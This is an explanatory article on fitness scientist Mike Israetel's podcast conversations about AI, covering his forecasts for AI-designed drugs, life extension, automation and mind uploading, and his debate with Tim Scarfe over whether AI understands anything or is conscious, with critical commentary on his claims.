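# Mike Israetel's podcast conversations about artificial intelligence

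## Who Mike Israetel is and where he has talked about AI

Mike Israetel is an American exercise scientist, competitive bodybuilder and co-founder of Renaissance Periodization (RP), a company that sells advice and software for training and dieting. Since at least December 2024 he has also talked about artificial intelligence on podcasts. He expects machines to become far more capable than any human within a few years and to make people much better off.

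Israetel's training is in sport. According to the notes on Peter Attia MD, the physician and podcaster's website, he studied movement science at the University of Michigan, took a master's degree in strength and conditioning at Appalachian State University, and worked for a year as a personal trainer in Manhattan alongside Nick Shaw, now RP's chief executive. He then earned a PhD in sport physiology at East Tennessee State University, and RP began while he was a doctoral student. He taught at the University of Central Missouri, Temple University and Lehman College in New York, but by early 2025 he had left teaching to work in business full time. The July 2025 blurb for Modern Wisdom's *Exercise Scientist's Masterclass On Motivation, Habits & Discipline* still described him as a Lehman professor.

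He started posting videos to YouTube in 2020. RP's own channel is about fitness, though it has carried at least one video asking whether AI can outmatch an exercise scientist on fitness knowledge. He keeps a second channel, Making Progress, for other subjects, and Shapira (2026), in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, recommends it to listeners as his channel on AI and futurism. (Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a show about whether AI will kill everyone.)

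Israetel is not an AI researcher and doesn't claim to be. Machine Learning Street Talk's *I Desperately Want To Live In The Matrix* (2025) reports that he calls himself a "dilettante" in AI. He knows it as a reader and a user, and as the co-founder of a company whose staff, he told Shapira, rely heavily on Anthropic's model Claude. How much weight his opinion deserves therefore depends on the subject. His doctorate is relevant when he explains how a muscle cell grows. When he predicts what drugs AI will find, he understands the physiology the drugs would act on, but his degrees don't cover drug design or the software. His views on machine consciousness, and on whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers, rest only on his arguments.

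### The terms, and his position

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Science Friday's *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, describing it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Some people use a slightly stricter definition. The introduction to Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), for example, refers to systems that could outperform all humans at every cognitive task.

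Israetel uses the term more loosely. In Jordan Harbinger's *The Future Belongs to the Medically Enhanced*, a 2025 conversation, he used the phrase "super intelligent machine" while praising ChatGPT because, he said, it can juggle perhaps fifty variables at once while a doctor manages three to seven. ChatGPT did not meet the definition above. With Shapira, he meant a much greater mind, so wise that people would look like dogs beside it. When he gives a date for superintelligence, it may be unclear which of the two he means.

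Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers and users intend. P(doom) is a half-joking term for the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. When Shapira asked for his in 2026, Israetel answered with a "bunch of zeros repeating" and a one somewhere after them, and said it was "overwhelmingly likely it'll be the opposite of doom". He also recalled saying on a podcast in 2025 that superintelligence could come as early as 2026, and he thought the forecast was holding up well.

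### The conversations

AI first came up through medicine. In *Exercise Scientist's Masterclass On Longevity*, episode 872 of his interview show Modern Wisdom, Chris Williamson (2024) asked Israetel how to live longer. To judge by Recall's *Exercise Scientist's Masterclass On Longevity* (2024), a timestamped machine summary, the first 45 minutes covered body weight, diet, sleep and exercise. They discussed AI as a way to find new drugs and reverse ageing, and went as far as mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a mind into a computer. Williamson's description of the episode doesn't mention AI.

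Attia's podcast, The Drive, is for people who take a close interest in medicine and longevity. According to its feed entry, Peter Attia MD's *The science of resistance training, building muscle, and anabolic steroid use* (2025) came out on 10 February 2025. Attia and Israetel discuss muscle and steroids for more than two hours, then spend about 25 minutes on AI, moving from drug development to simulated reality and what robots will do to human labour.

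Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for having his body constantly measured to try to age more slowly, interviewed Israetel on 26 March 2025. The episode included measurements of Israetel's grip strength, lung capacity and skin. Summify, an automatic summary service, lists AI and biotechnology among the episode's topics, along with fitness, steroids and online criticism. Shapira later said Israetel had done this interview after their first debate, but the March date contradicts that. Shapira either misremembered the order or had another appearance in mind.

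The first debate, *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* (Shapira, 2025), came out on 8 May 2025. The episode runs two and a quarter hours and is entirely about AI, from Israetel's P(doom) to whether a superintelligence would keep people around to study them. Shapira says it became his most popular episode. He volunteers for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and he makes the show to warn the public that AI could cause human extinction. The two debated again around May 2026, for just over two hours.

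Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, speaks to a different audience. His show, American Optimist, suits listeners who are hopeful about business and invention. Episode 110, *Dr. Mike Israetel on Miracle Drugs, the Aesthetic Revolution, Living to 200*, is short, and fewer than eight of its 42 minutes fall under the two headings on AI. One is about why Israetel is "obsessed" with AI, and the other is about misuse, threats and capabilities. Israetel has said the conversation took place in 2025 but has not named the month.

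Israetel has appeared twice on Jordan Harbinger's general-interest show, the friendliest of these settings. The two knew each other at the University of Michigan, where they sometimes lifted weights together. In episode 1109, *Fitness Myths and Science Based Solutions*, AI takes up less than six minutes near the end, when Harbinger asks about a future without exercise. At the start, Israetel also argues that diet soda is harmless by imagining an AI that has learned everything except what soda is and asking what it would conclude from the ingredients. Episode 1209 has roughly a quarter of an hour on drug discovery, AI doctors and self-driving cars. It dates from the late summer or autumn of 2025, since the men discuss GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, and Harbinger reads an advertisement about cooler weather. Episode 1109 came a hundred episodes earlier, so it probably dates from around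 the start of that year.

The longest conversation was on Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe's podcast for people who work on machine learning or follow it closely. The episode appeared on 24 December 2025, lasted almost three hours and, after a workout demonstration, dealt almost entirely with AI. Jared Feather, a professional bodybuilder and exercise physiologist, also took part. The episode's reading list includes Hubert Dreyfus's early attack on AI, John Searle's Chinese room argument against machine understanding, and Stevan Harnad's paper on symbol grounding, the problem of how symbols inside a system come to mean things in the world. A week later, on 31 December, Men's Health's *Strong Talk* released an episode in which Israetel and the magazine's fitness director, Ebenezer Samuel, discussed AI as a personal trainer.

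| Date | Host or show | Audience | Share about AI | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | Williamson, Modern Wisdom 872 | General, self-improvement | A minor part, mostly through medicine | Third-party summaries |
| About the start of 2025 | Jordan Harbinger, 1109 | General | Under 6 minutes of about 90 | Full transcript, uncorrected |
| 10 February 2025 | Peter Attia MD, The Drive 335 | Medicine and longevity | About 25 minutes of more than 150 | Chapter list, partial notes |
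| 26 March 2025 | Bryan Johnson | Longevity | One subject among several | Machine summary |
| 2025, month uncertain | Lonsdale, American Optimist 110 | Business and technology | Under 8 minutes of 42 | Chapter list |
| 8 May 2025 | Shapira, Doom Debates | AI risk | All | Chapter list |
| Late summer or autumn 2025 | Jordan Harbinger, 1209 | General | About 15 minutes of 80 | Full transcript, uncorrected |
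| 24 December 2025 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Machine learning | Nearly all of 176 minutes | Chapter list, transcript on an outside site |
| 31 December 2025 | Men's Health, Strong Talk | People who train | A substantial part | Magazine article with quotations |
| About May 2026 | Shapira, Doom Debates | AI risk | Nearly all of about 127 minutes | Full transcript |

Israetel's discussions of AI with Attia, Lonsdale and Harbinger together last less than an hour. Outside Doom Debates, then, most of what he has said about AI at any length, and nearly all of what he has said about it under questioning by people who know the field, comes from one long session in December 2025. The table excludes some of his other appearances, such as episode 970 of Williamson's Modern Wisdom, on motivation, which lists willpower, habits and resilience as its subjects but not AI.

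### What he can be held to

The second Doom Debates episode is the most reliable source, because Shapira published a clean transcript with a timestamp for every remark. Harbinger's two transcripts are also complete, but a notice at the top of each warns that it was generated by software and has not been corrected. Israetel's surname appears as "Rael" and "Riel", ChatGPT appears as "Chacha PT", and the names of some experimental drugs are unrecognisable. His arguments are still clear, because he tends to make a point three or four times with a new analogy each time. Any figure or drug name taken from these two transcripts is worth checking against the recording.

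Summaries are much weaker evidence. In its digest of the conversation with Williamson, the company Shortform reports that Israetel predicted significant advances in longevity "by 2024", but the episode came out in December 2024. Shortform also credits some of the discussion to unnamed "other experts", although Israetel was the only guest. The digest is reliable enough to establish that he talked about AI-designed drugs and mind uploading, and roughly how hopeful he was, but not to attribute a prediction for a specific year to him.

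The free written record is even thinner for Attia and Lonsdale. Attia keeps his full show notes for paying members, and the public part stops long before AI comes up. Chapter headings are the host's words, so one like "AI Misuse, Threats, and Capabilities" gives the subject but not what Israetel said about it. The written source for his best-known remark to Lonsdale, a forecast of superintelligence as early as 2026, is his own recollection in the second debate, when he was pleased with how the forecast was turning out. People remember their good forecasts more readily than their bad ones, and he may have hedged more at the time.

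There are two written accounts of the Strong Talk episode, and they agree. One is an article in Men's Health. The other, Calf Kicker's *Dr. Mike Israetel Is In Love With AI, But Finds It Lacking*, is a hostile post on a martial-arts blog that quotes some of the same sentences almost word for word. The post accuses Israetel of finding fault with AI where it threatens his income. He does have a financial interest, since RP sells a training app that an AI coach could replace. But in the same conversation he predicted that within a few years AI would design, adjust and coach people's workouts, which goes against that interest. Calf Kicker also reprints some older and more emotional remarks of his about GPT-4 without saying when or where he made them, so they are of little use for tracing how his views have changed.

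## What he says AI will do for health, ageing, work and daily life

Israetel's case for optimism starts with the human body. He made it most fully on The Jordan Harbinger Show in the second half of 2025, beginning with a weight-loss drug already on the market and ending by describing a world in which most people take five or six AI-designed medicines.

### Why a healthy person might take drugs

The drug on the market is tirzepatide, a GLP-1 drug. GLP-1 drugs reduce appetite by imitating a gut hormone, and tirzepatide also imitates a second one. Israetel credits it with benefits that don't depend on losing weight, such as lower blood pressure, less inflammation and weaker cravings for alcohol and cigarettes. He told Harbinger that the average person would be healthier on it than off it, even after counting the risks.

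Israetel says drugs have something to fix even in a healthy person, because the body is a very complex machine with plenty of faults and is always ageing. He thinks the common objection that a healthy body needs no fixing treats it as close to perfect until junk food and cigarettes spoil it. Toothbrushes, vaccines and air conditioning already leave people better off than nature did. He had defended diet soda the same way in his earlier appearance on The Jordan Harbinger Show, pointing out that pillows are artificial too. He also gave Williamson an evolutionary reason, saying that early humans would probably die by about 27, so their bodies gained little from spending energy on long-term DNA repair. That figure is misleading, because deaths in childhood pulled the average down and many people who survived childhood grew old. But his argument only requires that evolutionary pressure weaken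 with age, which it does.

This is a good reason to think a drug could improve a healthy body, but it doesn't show that any particular drug does. Israetel says that for most of the 20th century, side effects were so bad that only sick people should have taken drugs. He compared taking them to cutting off a toe, which a parent would do to free a kidnapped child but nobody would do for no reason. By his account, drugs that did a healthy person no net harm appeared five or ten years ago, and a few now do net good. He expects that in another five or ten years, people who refuse them will be far less healthy than everyone else, and he likened these people to the Amish, who live without electricity.

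Harbinger was uneasy about this. He is 45 and doesn't even take Tylenol for a headache, and part of him felt tirzepatide must have harms nobody knows about yet. Israetel replied that people have taken GLP-1 drugs for 20 years, so doctors already know the long-term side effects of the class. He also said that doing nothing is dangerous, since everyone's health declines until they die. "The default is not safety," he said. He compared doing nothing to staying in a tent in lion country with a radio fifty feet away, which feels safe even though the water will run out.

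He is right that refusing a drug carries a risk, but taking it may carry a bigger one. The 20-year record is of limited help in comparing the two because most of it comes from people with diabetes or obesity, who had more to gain than a lean and healthy listener. Israetel did say that people should only *consider* tirzepatide, talk to a doctor, and perhaps try it for a few months while watching their blood tests, and Harbinger let the matter drop. Those tests could show that inflammation had fallen, but they would probably miss a harm that is rare or takes ten years to appear.

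According to Summify's *The Future of Fitness*, Bryan Johnson told Israetel that he had taken rapamycin, a transplant drug that some people use hoping to slow ageing, and had stopped because of its side effects.

### How AI would make better drugs

Israetel described ordinary drug discovery to Harbinger as educated guesswork. Chemists think of a molecule that might help, make it and give it to animals, which often die or barely benefit. A company can spend years and sometimes billions of dollars without success. With AI, he said, researchers can model the drug and its receptor (the part of a cell it acts on) on a computer, then change the molecule bit by bit and score hundreds of thousands of versions for benefits and side effects. Only the best five or so go into rats or mice, and by then the researchers are "99% of the way to the truth".

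He expected these drugs to enter human trials in 2027 and to be ten times more beneficial than any earlier drug, with a tenth of the side effects. They would also become easier to take. Biologics, which are large, fragile molecules, often require a hospital infusion and, he said, can cost $10,000 a dose. Drugs like tirzepatide must be refrigerated and injected. He thought companies would find pills that had the same effects and cost about a cent a day, and have them on sale in 2028 or 2029. Later, a single change to a person's DNA would make the body produce the drug itself.

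Harbinger didn't question any of these numbers or ask what "ten times" measures. At its highest dose, tirzepatide reduces a person's body weight by about a fifth, so a drug couldn't be ten times as good on that measure. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because a drug that enters human trials in 2027 and reaches pharmacies by 2029 has two years to complete a process that usually takes most of a decade.

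### What trials of AI-designed drugs have found

AI-designed drugs had reached human trials years before Israetel spoke. One of the best documented is rentosertib, from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis.

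Xu and colleagues published a mid-stage trial of it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

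That is encouraging, because people with this disease normally lose lung capacity and the older drugs mostly just slow the loss. But the groups were so small that the margins of error overlapped. Fifteen of the 18 patients on that dose had at least one adverse event, against 12 of the 17 on placebo, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. It may turn out to be a good drug, but it doesn't look like the tenfold leap Israetel described.

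Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked at the wider record in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works, four out of ten succeeded, which is about normal. These numbers are small and predate the best current models, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, and hadn't yet become much better at identifying which molecules would treat a disease. Phase 2 failures often happen because researchers were wrong about the disease, and searching through 500,000 variants of a molecule doesn't help much if the molecule acts on the wrong target.

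Trials in people also take time that a faster computer can't save. To test a drug meant to prevent heart attacks, researchers have to wait for heart attacks to happen in the comparison group. They also need many participants to detect rare harms. If a side effect strikes one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing even one case (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Detecting rare harms matters more for the drugs Israetel is most excited about, because healthy people have less to gain from a drug and so should accept less risk. AI could still speed up drug development a lot by reducing the number of bad candidates that enter trials, and companies can run many trials at once, but each successful drug would still need years of testing.

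One of his own examples shows why. He told Harbinger about an "exercise mimetic", a drug that gives the body some of the effects of exercise, and said it would protect muscle while people lost fat. The automated transcript garbles the name, but the sound and description fit azelaprag, a drug from the company BioAge. BioAge halted its phase 2 trial of azelaprag in December 2024, after liver enzymes rose in some participants, and gave up on the drug a month later. If that is the drug he meant, Israetel was recommending it to listeners more than six months after that. As he said, chemists designed it without AI, but a drug designed with AI could fail in the same way.

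### Reversing ageing

Israetel told Williamson in December 2024 that powerful medicines would eliminate heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's in the late 2020s and early 2030s. The average person would then live into their mid-80s, and far fewer people would die in their 60s. He expects later treatments to change how a person's DNA is expressed and return the body to roughly the state of a 22-year-old. He used the phrase "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which ageing no longer kills people. He advised people to stay alive until 2035, when he thinks biotechnology will be able to keep them alive from then on.

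The two obstacles he named are getting genetic changes into an adult's cells and predicting how large numbers of changes will interact. He expects AI to help with both, and to help with prediction by simulating the body's metabolism. He is confident about the dates because he sees historical progress as exponential and says people underestimate it by extending a straight line from the recent past. People do have this bias, but an exponential trend in computing doesn't guarantee one in medicine, where much of the work is waiting to see what happens to patients.

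In the same conversation he said that no supplement had been shown to extend life, and that even NMN, one of the more promising, had too few studies in too few populations. He doesn't hold his own forecasts to anything like that standard. Neither written summary of the episode includes an objection from Williamson. One lists counterarguments, including that age reversal is unproven in humans, but the summary company wrote them.

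The field has since moved beyond the cell cultures and small animals that were all Israetel cited in 2024. In August 2026 the biologist David Sinclair, whom Israetel had named as an early advocate of age reversal, appeared on Williamson's episode *"Age Reversal Is Coming." Inside The First Human Trials*. Sinclair described restoring sight to blind mice by resetting the age of their cells, and said that trials in people were under way. He was talking about his own research, and a trial in progress is still far from giving anyone a 22-year-old body.

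Israetel made similar predictions to the other health and business hosts. According to Peter Attia MD, Attia and Israetel spent about 12 minutes on using AI to reverse ageing and disease, and another five or six on faster drug development. Lonsdale seems to have been receptive already, since he introduced his episode by saying that living to 200 is "not as far-fetched as we think". He also reported that Israetel believes an "aesthetic revolution" will change the world for the better from the 2030s.

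Looks matter so much to this forecast partly because, as Israetel told Harbinger, "vanity wins against every opponent." He said people may resist a drug that lowers their risk of disease, but they will want one that regrows their hair or gives them younger skin, and they will feel foolish holding out once their friends have taken it. He and Johnson also discussed using appearance to interest people in living longer, and what people would live for if technology offered radical life extension or even immortality. According to Summify, they agreed that humanity would have to rethink its purpose and look beyond short-term pleasures, but there is no sign that they settled on a particular purpose.

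### Doctors, drivers and jobs

Israetel expects AI to take over much of medical practice as well. Harbinger had asked ChatGPT about his mother's medicines. It warned him that two of them were dangerous together, and her doctor agreed. Israetel suggested also asking the model to criticize its own analysis five times. After that, he said, "you don't have to worry about hallucination that much". (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) Repeated checking can catch careless mistakes, but it works less well on errors that come from the model's training, because each check relies on the same training.

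For now he wants patients to run everything past a doctor, but he wouldn't keep that rule for long. If an AI were ten times smarter than a doctor, he would have the doctor sign off only on matters of life and death. At a hundred times he wouldn't want the doctor involved at all, and at a thousand times he thinks consulting the doctor would be like consulting a dog about surgery. He estimated that AI was getting ten times smarter roughly every six months, though he admitted he didn't know the exact figure, and Harbinger didn't ask how anyone would measure it.

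Israetel said much the same about driving. He had just bought a Tesla, was impressed that its cameras cover every direction at once, and asked why anyone would still let humans drive in five years. Harbinger, who has been saying this for years, agreed enthusiastically. Israetel said that within a few years society would have to start "pulling humans out" of many tasks because it wouldn't need them there, but neither man asked what the doctors and drivers would do for a living.

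Other hosts did cover that subject. Attia gave it part of a seven-minute segment, and Machine Learning Street Talk has a nine-minute segment near the end titled "Economics of ASI: Will We Be Useless?" The episode's notes for that segment cite two books. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what could give life meaning once technology has solved every practical problem. In *Technofeudalism*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that the owners of digital platforms now collect rent from everyone else, much as feudal lords did.

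Israetel's views on who would benefit are clearest in his argument with Harbinger about drug prices. Harbinger guessed that tirzepatide cost $800 a month and thought insurers and out-of-date doctors would delay the new medicines for about 30 years. Israetel thought almost everyone would be taking them in ten. He said that if one company charges $150 a month, a rival will charge $50 and another $10. He compared the drugs to the iPhone, which he said was for rich people and technology enthusiasts at first and for everybody two years later. He also expected insurers to help, because paying for a cheap pill today saves them a $100,000 heart operation in ten years.

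Competition would probably bring prices down, though patents can delay it for years. The argument about insurers is weaker, because Americans often change insurer when they change jobs, so the company that pays for the pill may not be the one that saves on the operation. Israetel also imagined a free market in which people who take approved drugs pay perhaps $50 or $100 a month for insurance and people who refuse pay $500. He describes himself as close to a libertarian and told listeners never to take anything they don't want, but under his scheme a poor person might not be able to afford to refuse. Harbinger said there were surely downsides that listeners would email him about, but he didn't name any.

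Cheap goods also don't help much if people have no income. This is the harder part of the worry about becoming useless, and he didn't address it when he spoke to Harbinger. Inequality came up again for four minutes in the Machine Learning Street Talk episode, under the heading of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The example in the episode's notes is retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug that imitates three hormones, one more than tirzepatide.

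### Uploading, simulated worlds and suffering

Israetel expects people to replace parts of their bodies with machines and eventually to leave their bodies altogether. He told Williamson that artificial limbs and eyes would become so good that healthy people would choose them. Mind uploading would come next, with a simulation of the scanned brain running in a robot body or in the cloud. An uploaded person could speed up their own thinking, or live as a pirate or the hero of a fantasy world. Short of a catastrophe, people might no longer die.

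One difficulty is that the upload seems to be a copy, and the original still dies. Israetel says both are equally the real person. He points out that the brain constantly replaces its molecules, and nobody thinks this kills anyone. But ordinary replacement is gradual and leaves one person, whereas copying leaves two, who will go on to have different lives. Derek Parfit, a philosopher who wrote about cases like this in the 1980s, concluded that identity isn't what matters, and that having a future person with one's memories and character is about as good as surviving. Israetel's view depends on something like that being true. It also depends on a simulated brain having experiences, which people dispute.

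The Machine Learning Street Talk episode has a nine-minute segment on uploading and the future of love, and a later four-minute segment called "The Matrix & The Value of Suffering". *The Matrix* is a 1999 film in which machines keep people in a simulated world without their knowledge. The episode takes its title from Israetel's wish to live in that world, which most viewers see as a nightmare.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against this kind of life in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and thought most would refuse to plug in for good because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. His objection has more force against a private fantasy than against a simulated world full of other uploaded people, where friendships and achievements would involve real others.

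A designed world could leave out suffering, but in the film, human minds rejected the machines' first simulation, which was a paradise. Israetel treated hardship as a means to an end when he spoke with Harbinger, although he has spent his adult life on a sport that involves a lot of voluntary discomfort. "The grind is cool until the grind grinds you down," he said about people who diet too hard, and he looks forward to pills that produce much of the effect of exercise. On that view, there is no reason to keep hardship once something easier produces the same result. Harbinger recalled an opposite instinct at 19, when he turned down codeine after having his wisdom teeth out, partly to see how much pain he could take.

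## Whether AI understands anything or is conscious

Mind uploading and the simulated world Israetel says he would love to live in work only if a mind can run on something other than a brain. Israetel thinks it can, but Tim Scarfe doubts it. They argued for more than an hour on Machine Learning Street Talk about whether AI understands anything.

A month later, Scarfe replayed a short clip of the argument in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Every Brain Metaphor in History Has Been Wrong* (2026), and it is good evidence of what each man said. For the other disputes, the show's notes list subjects and works cited but not who argued what, so this section uses the standard arguments on each side.

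### Whether understanding needs a body

In the clip, Scarfe attacks functionalism, which he calls the biggest misconception in AI. Functionalists hold that a thing has a mind because of how its parts work together, whatever those parts are made of. Scarfe borrows his objection from the philosopher Anna Ciaunica, who compares the mind to a mountain climb. He says functionalists look only at the summit, where a mind can reason and play chess. He thinks the route up and what the mountain is made of matter too.

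Israetel answered that bodily experience seems just as empty of understanding if you break it down far enough. Climbing mountains and touching things, he said, come down to "neural network pings from groups of neurons", and by that standard nobody truly knows anything. He added that a helicopter can climb a mountain much better than a person but can't reason or plan at all.

The remark about neurons is the better of the two. People often dismiss AI as "just" arithmetic, which doesn't show that it lacks understanding, because an equally low-level description of a brain would leave out human understanding too. But rebutting that argument doesn't show that AI understands anything. Scarfe could still say that the signals in a climber's brain come from the mountain, while a language model gets its information from what climbers wrote.

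Scarfe argued that something about climbing a mountain might be necessary for thought, not that getting up the mountain is enough. The helicopter example rules out only the second claim. It arguably supports his, since a helicopter reaches the same summit without learning anything a climber learns. When Scarfe replayed the clip, he joked that if function is all that matters, "we should just start using helicopters."

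In Scarfe's summary, Israetel holds that if something produces intelligent outputs, it doesn't matter whether it runs on silicon or neurons. Sean Carroll, the physicist who hosts the Mindscape podcast, similarly describes the origins of computational functionalism as the idea that "what really matters is the output of the computation". Most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so they might deny that a machine has a mind if it gave a person's answers by a very different process. As Scarfe reports it, Israetel refers to "information processing" without specifying which kinds count.

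The oldest work in the episode's notes is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965. Dreyfus argued that people don't think by following explicit rules. A good chess player sees at a glance which part of the board matters, and a listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. In later work he emphasised the role of the body. The usual reply is that Dreyfus was attacking programs with hand-written rules, and that neural networks learn this sort of judgement from examples. He accepted that part of his criticism didn't apply to networks, but thought they would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do.

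In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) agree with Israetel on one important point. They see no difference in principle between choosing an action in physical space and choosing one in a more abstract space, such as language. If they are right, there is no special reason to expect a robot that learns to walk to understand more than a chatbot does.

### What a machine can learn without touching anything

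The next segment is about neutrinos, which show that people can understand something no human body has ever sensed. Trillions of these particles pass through every person each second, and nobody feels them. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 because energy seemed to go missing in a type of radioactive decay, and nobody detected one until 1956.

That helps Israetel, but less than it seems to. The notes for this segment cite *The Brain Abstracted* by Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at Edinburgh who has strongly influenced Scarfe. She compares scientific knowledge to touch, because scientists have to handle and change things to learn about them. Even the neutrino became an established fact only after physicists put tanks of liquid next to a nuclear reactor.

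In a 1990 paper on symbol grounding, Stevan Harnad illustrated this difficulty by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more symbols, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. His solution was to tie some words directly to what the senses can pick out and build the others from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse" alone. A physicist might build "neutrino" in the same way, from ideas like particle and collision that began with ordinary objects. So Harnad can accept the neutrino example and still ask whether a language model has any grounded words to start from.

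One reply is that many models now learn from pictures and sound as well as text. Another is that text reflects much of the world's structure. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained only on text. A system with a good map knows something about where places are, which the dictionary argument suggests it shouldn't, though Harnad could fairly answer that having a map isn't the same as having been anywhere.

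Video is a harder case, because it shows how things move but doesn't let the viewer move them. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried a second kitten around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walker learned to avoid a steep drop and to put out its paws as it neared a surface. The passenger did neither until it had spent time moving about freely.

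Machines seem to need less of this than kittens do. In 2025 researchers at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. The model learned mostly from watching, though the researchers still needed some data that linked actions to their results. The notes for the YouTube segment also include an instruction to picture an AT-AT, the giant walking tank from *Star Wars*. Everyone who knows how an AT-AT walks learned it from a film, which is weak evidence that video can teach how things move.

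### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

Even a machine with plenty of data might answer questions without understanding them. John Searle made the best-known argument for this in 1980. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up which characters to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

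The standard reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system that does understand it. This sounds absurd partly because people picture a slim rulebook. A real one would have to hold an enormous amount of information about the world, and working through a single answer by hand might take longer than a lifetime, so intuitions about such a strange case are weak evidence for either side.

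Searle also gave the fire and water argument its classic form. Nobody thinks a computer simulation of a fire will burn down the neighbourhood, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave anyone wet, so he saw no reason to think simulated understanding was real. But a simulated calculator gives real sums, and a chess program plays real chess. A good enough simulation of understanding would therefore be real if understanding is an ability, like adding, but not if it is more like being wet.

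In his special edition, Scarfe discusses a version of this dispute with the AI researcher Joscha Bach. Bach points out that Minecraft runs equally well on a Mac and a PC, and that nobody inside the game could tell which machine it was running on. He concludes that the pattern is real in its own right and has its own effects, whatever hardware it runs on. Scarfe replies that the voltages and electrons differ completely between the two machines, and that the sameness exists only in how people describe them. His reply goes too far, because a chess program will beat the same opponents on either machine, however anyone describes it.

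Chirimuuta also asks why comparing minds with computers seems so natural. According to Stellar Moments' *The Brain Isn't a Computer, and That Matters More Than You Think* (2026), she thinks centuries of philosophical choices have nudged people into treating minds as mechanisms. Descartes compared the nerves to the hydraulic statues in French royal gardens, and later scientists compared them to telegraphs and then to telephone switchboards. This history is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't show that the latest comparison is wrong. A viewer commenting on the Machine Learning Street Talk video noted that telegraphs and switchboards handle information too, and that computation is a mathematical idea not tied to any one machine.

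The notes to the Israetel episode also cite Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. McCorduck noticed that each time a computer managed something new, critics decided that the task hadn't required real thinking. Scarfe asked John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, what understanding adds to prediction. Jumper said that understanding something means predicting it from facts that fit on an index card and can be passed on to another person. That is a useful test, but an AI could pass it by writing a short explanation that works.

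### Consciousness and zombies

Consciousness is separate from capability, because a system might be very capable and feel nothing. A guest on the podcast of Lawfare, a website about law and national security, said that being conscious just means having experiences, and distinguished this from intelligence and language.

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person, and talks and acts the same way, but has no experiences. David Chalmers, who popularized the idea in the 1990s, argues that if such a being is even possible, then physical facts alone don't guarantee consciousness. Critics reply that being able to imagine a thing doesn't make it possible. They also point out that a zombie would insist it was conscious for the same physical reasons as everyone else, which makes it hard to see how real experiences could affect what people say about them.

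Chalmers thinks that, in the actual world, a silicon copy of a brain with the same fine-grained organisation would be conscious, so an uploaded mind of that kind would not be a zombie. He imagines replacing a person's neurons with chips one at a time. The person would behave normally throughout, and it is hard to believe that their experience would fade without their noticing. This supports Israetel's view of uploading, but it gives little reason to think a chatbot is conscious, because nobody built it as a copy of a brain.

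People have good grounds for assuming that other people aren't zombies. *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a post on a University of Southampton blog, lists shared anatomy, genes and development among them. A language model shares only behaviour with people, and it learned to talk about feelings from people who had them. What it says about feelings is therefore much weaker evidence of consciousness than the same words from a person.

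### Whether models reason, and whether they have to keep learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested such models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions and failed completely on large ones. Critics replied that some of the failures happened only because the solutions were so long. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767, and most people would also fail to solve stacks that size with a pencil. A model could write a short program that solved the puzzle even when it couldn't list every move.

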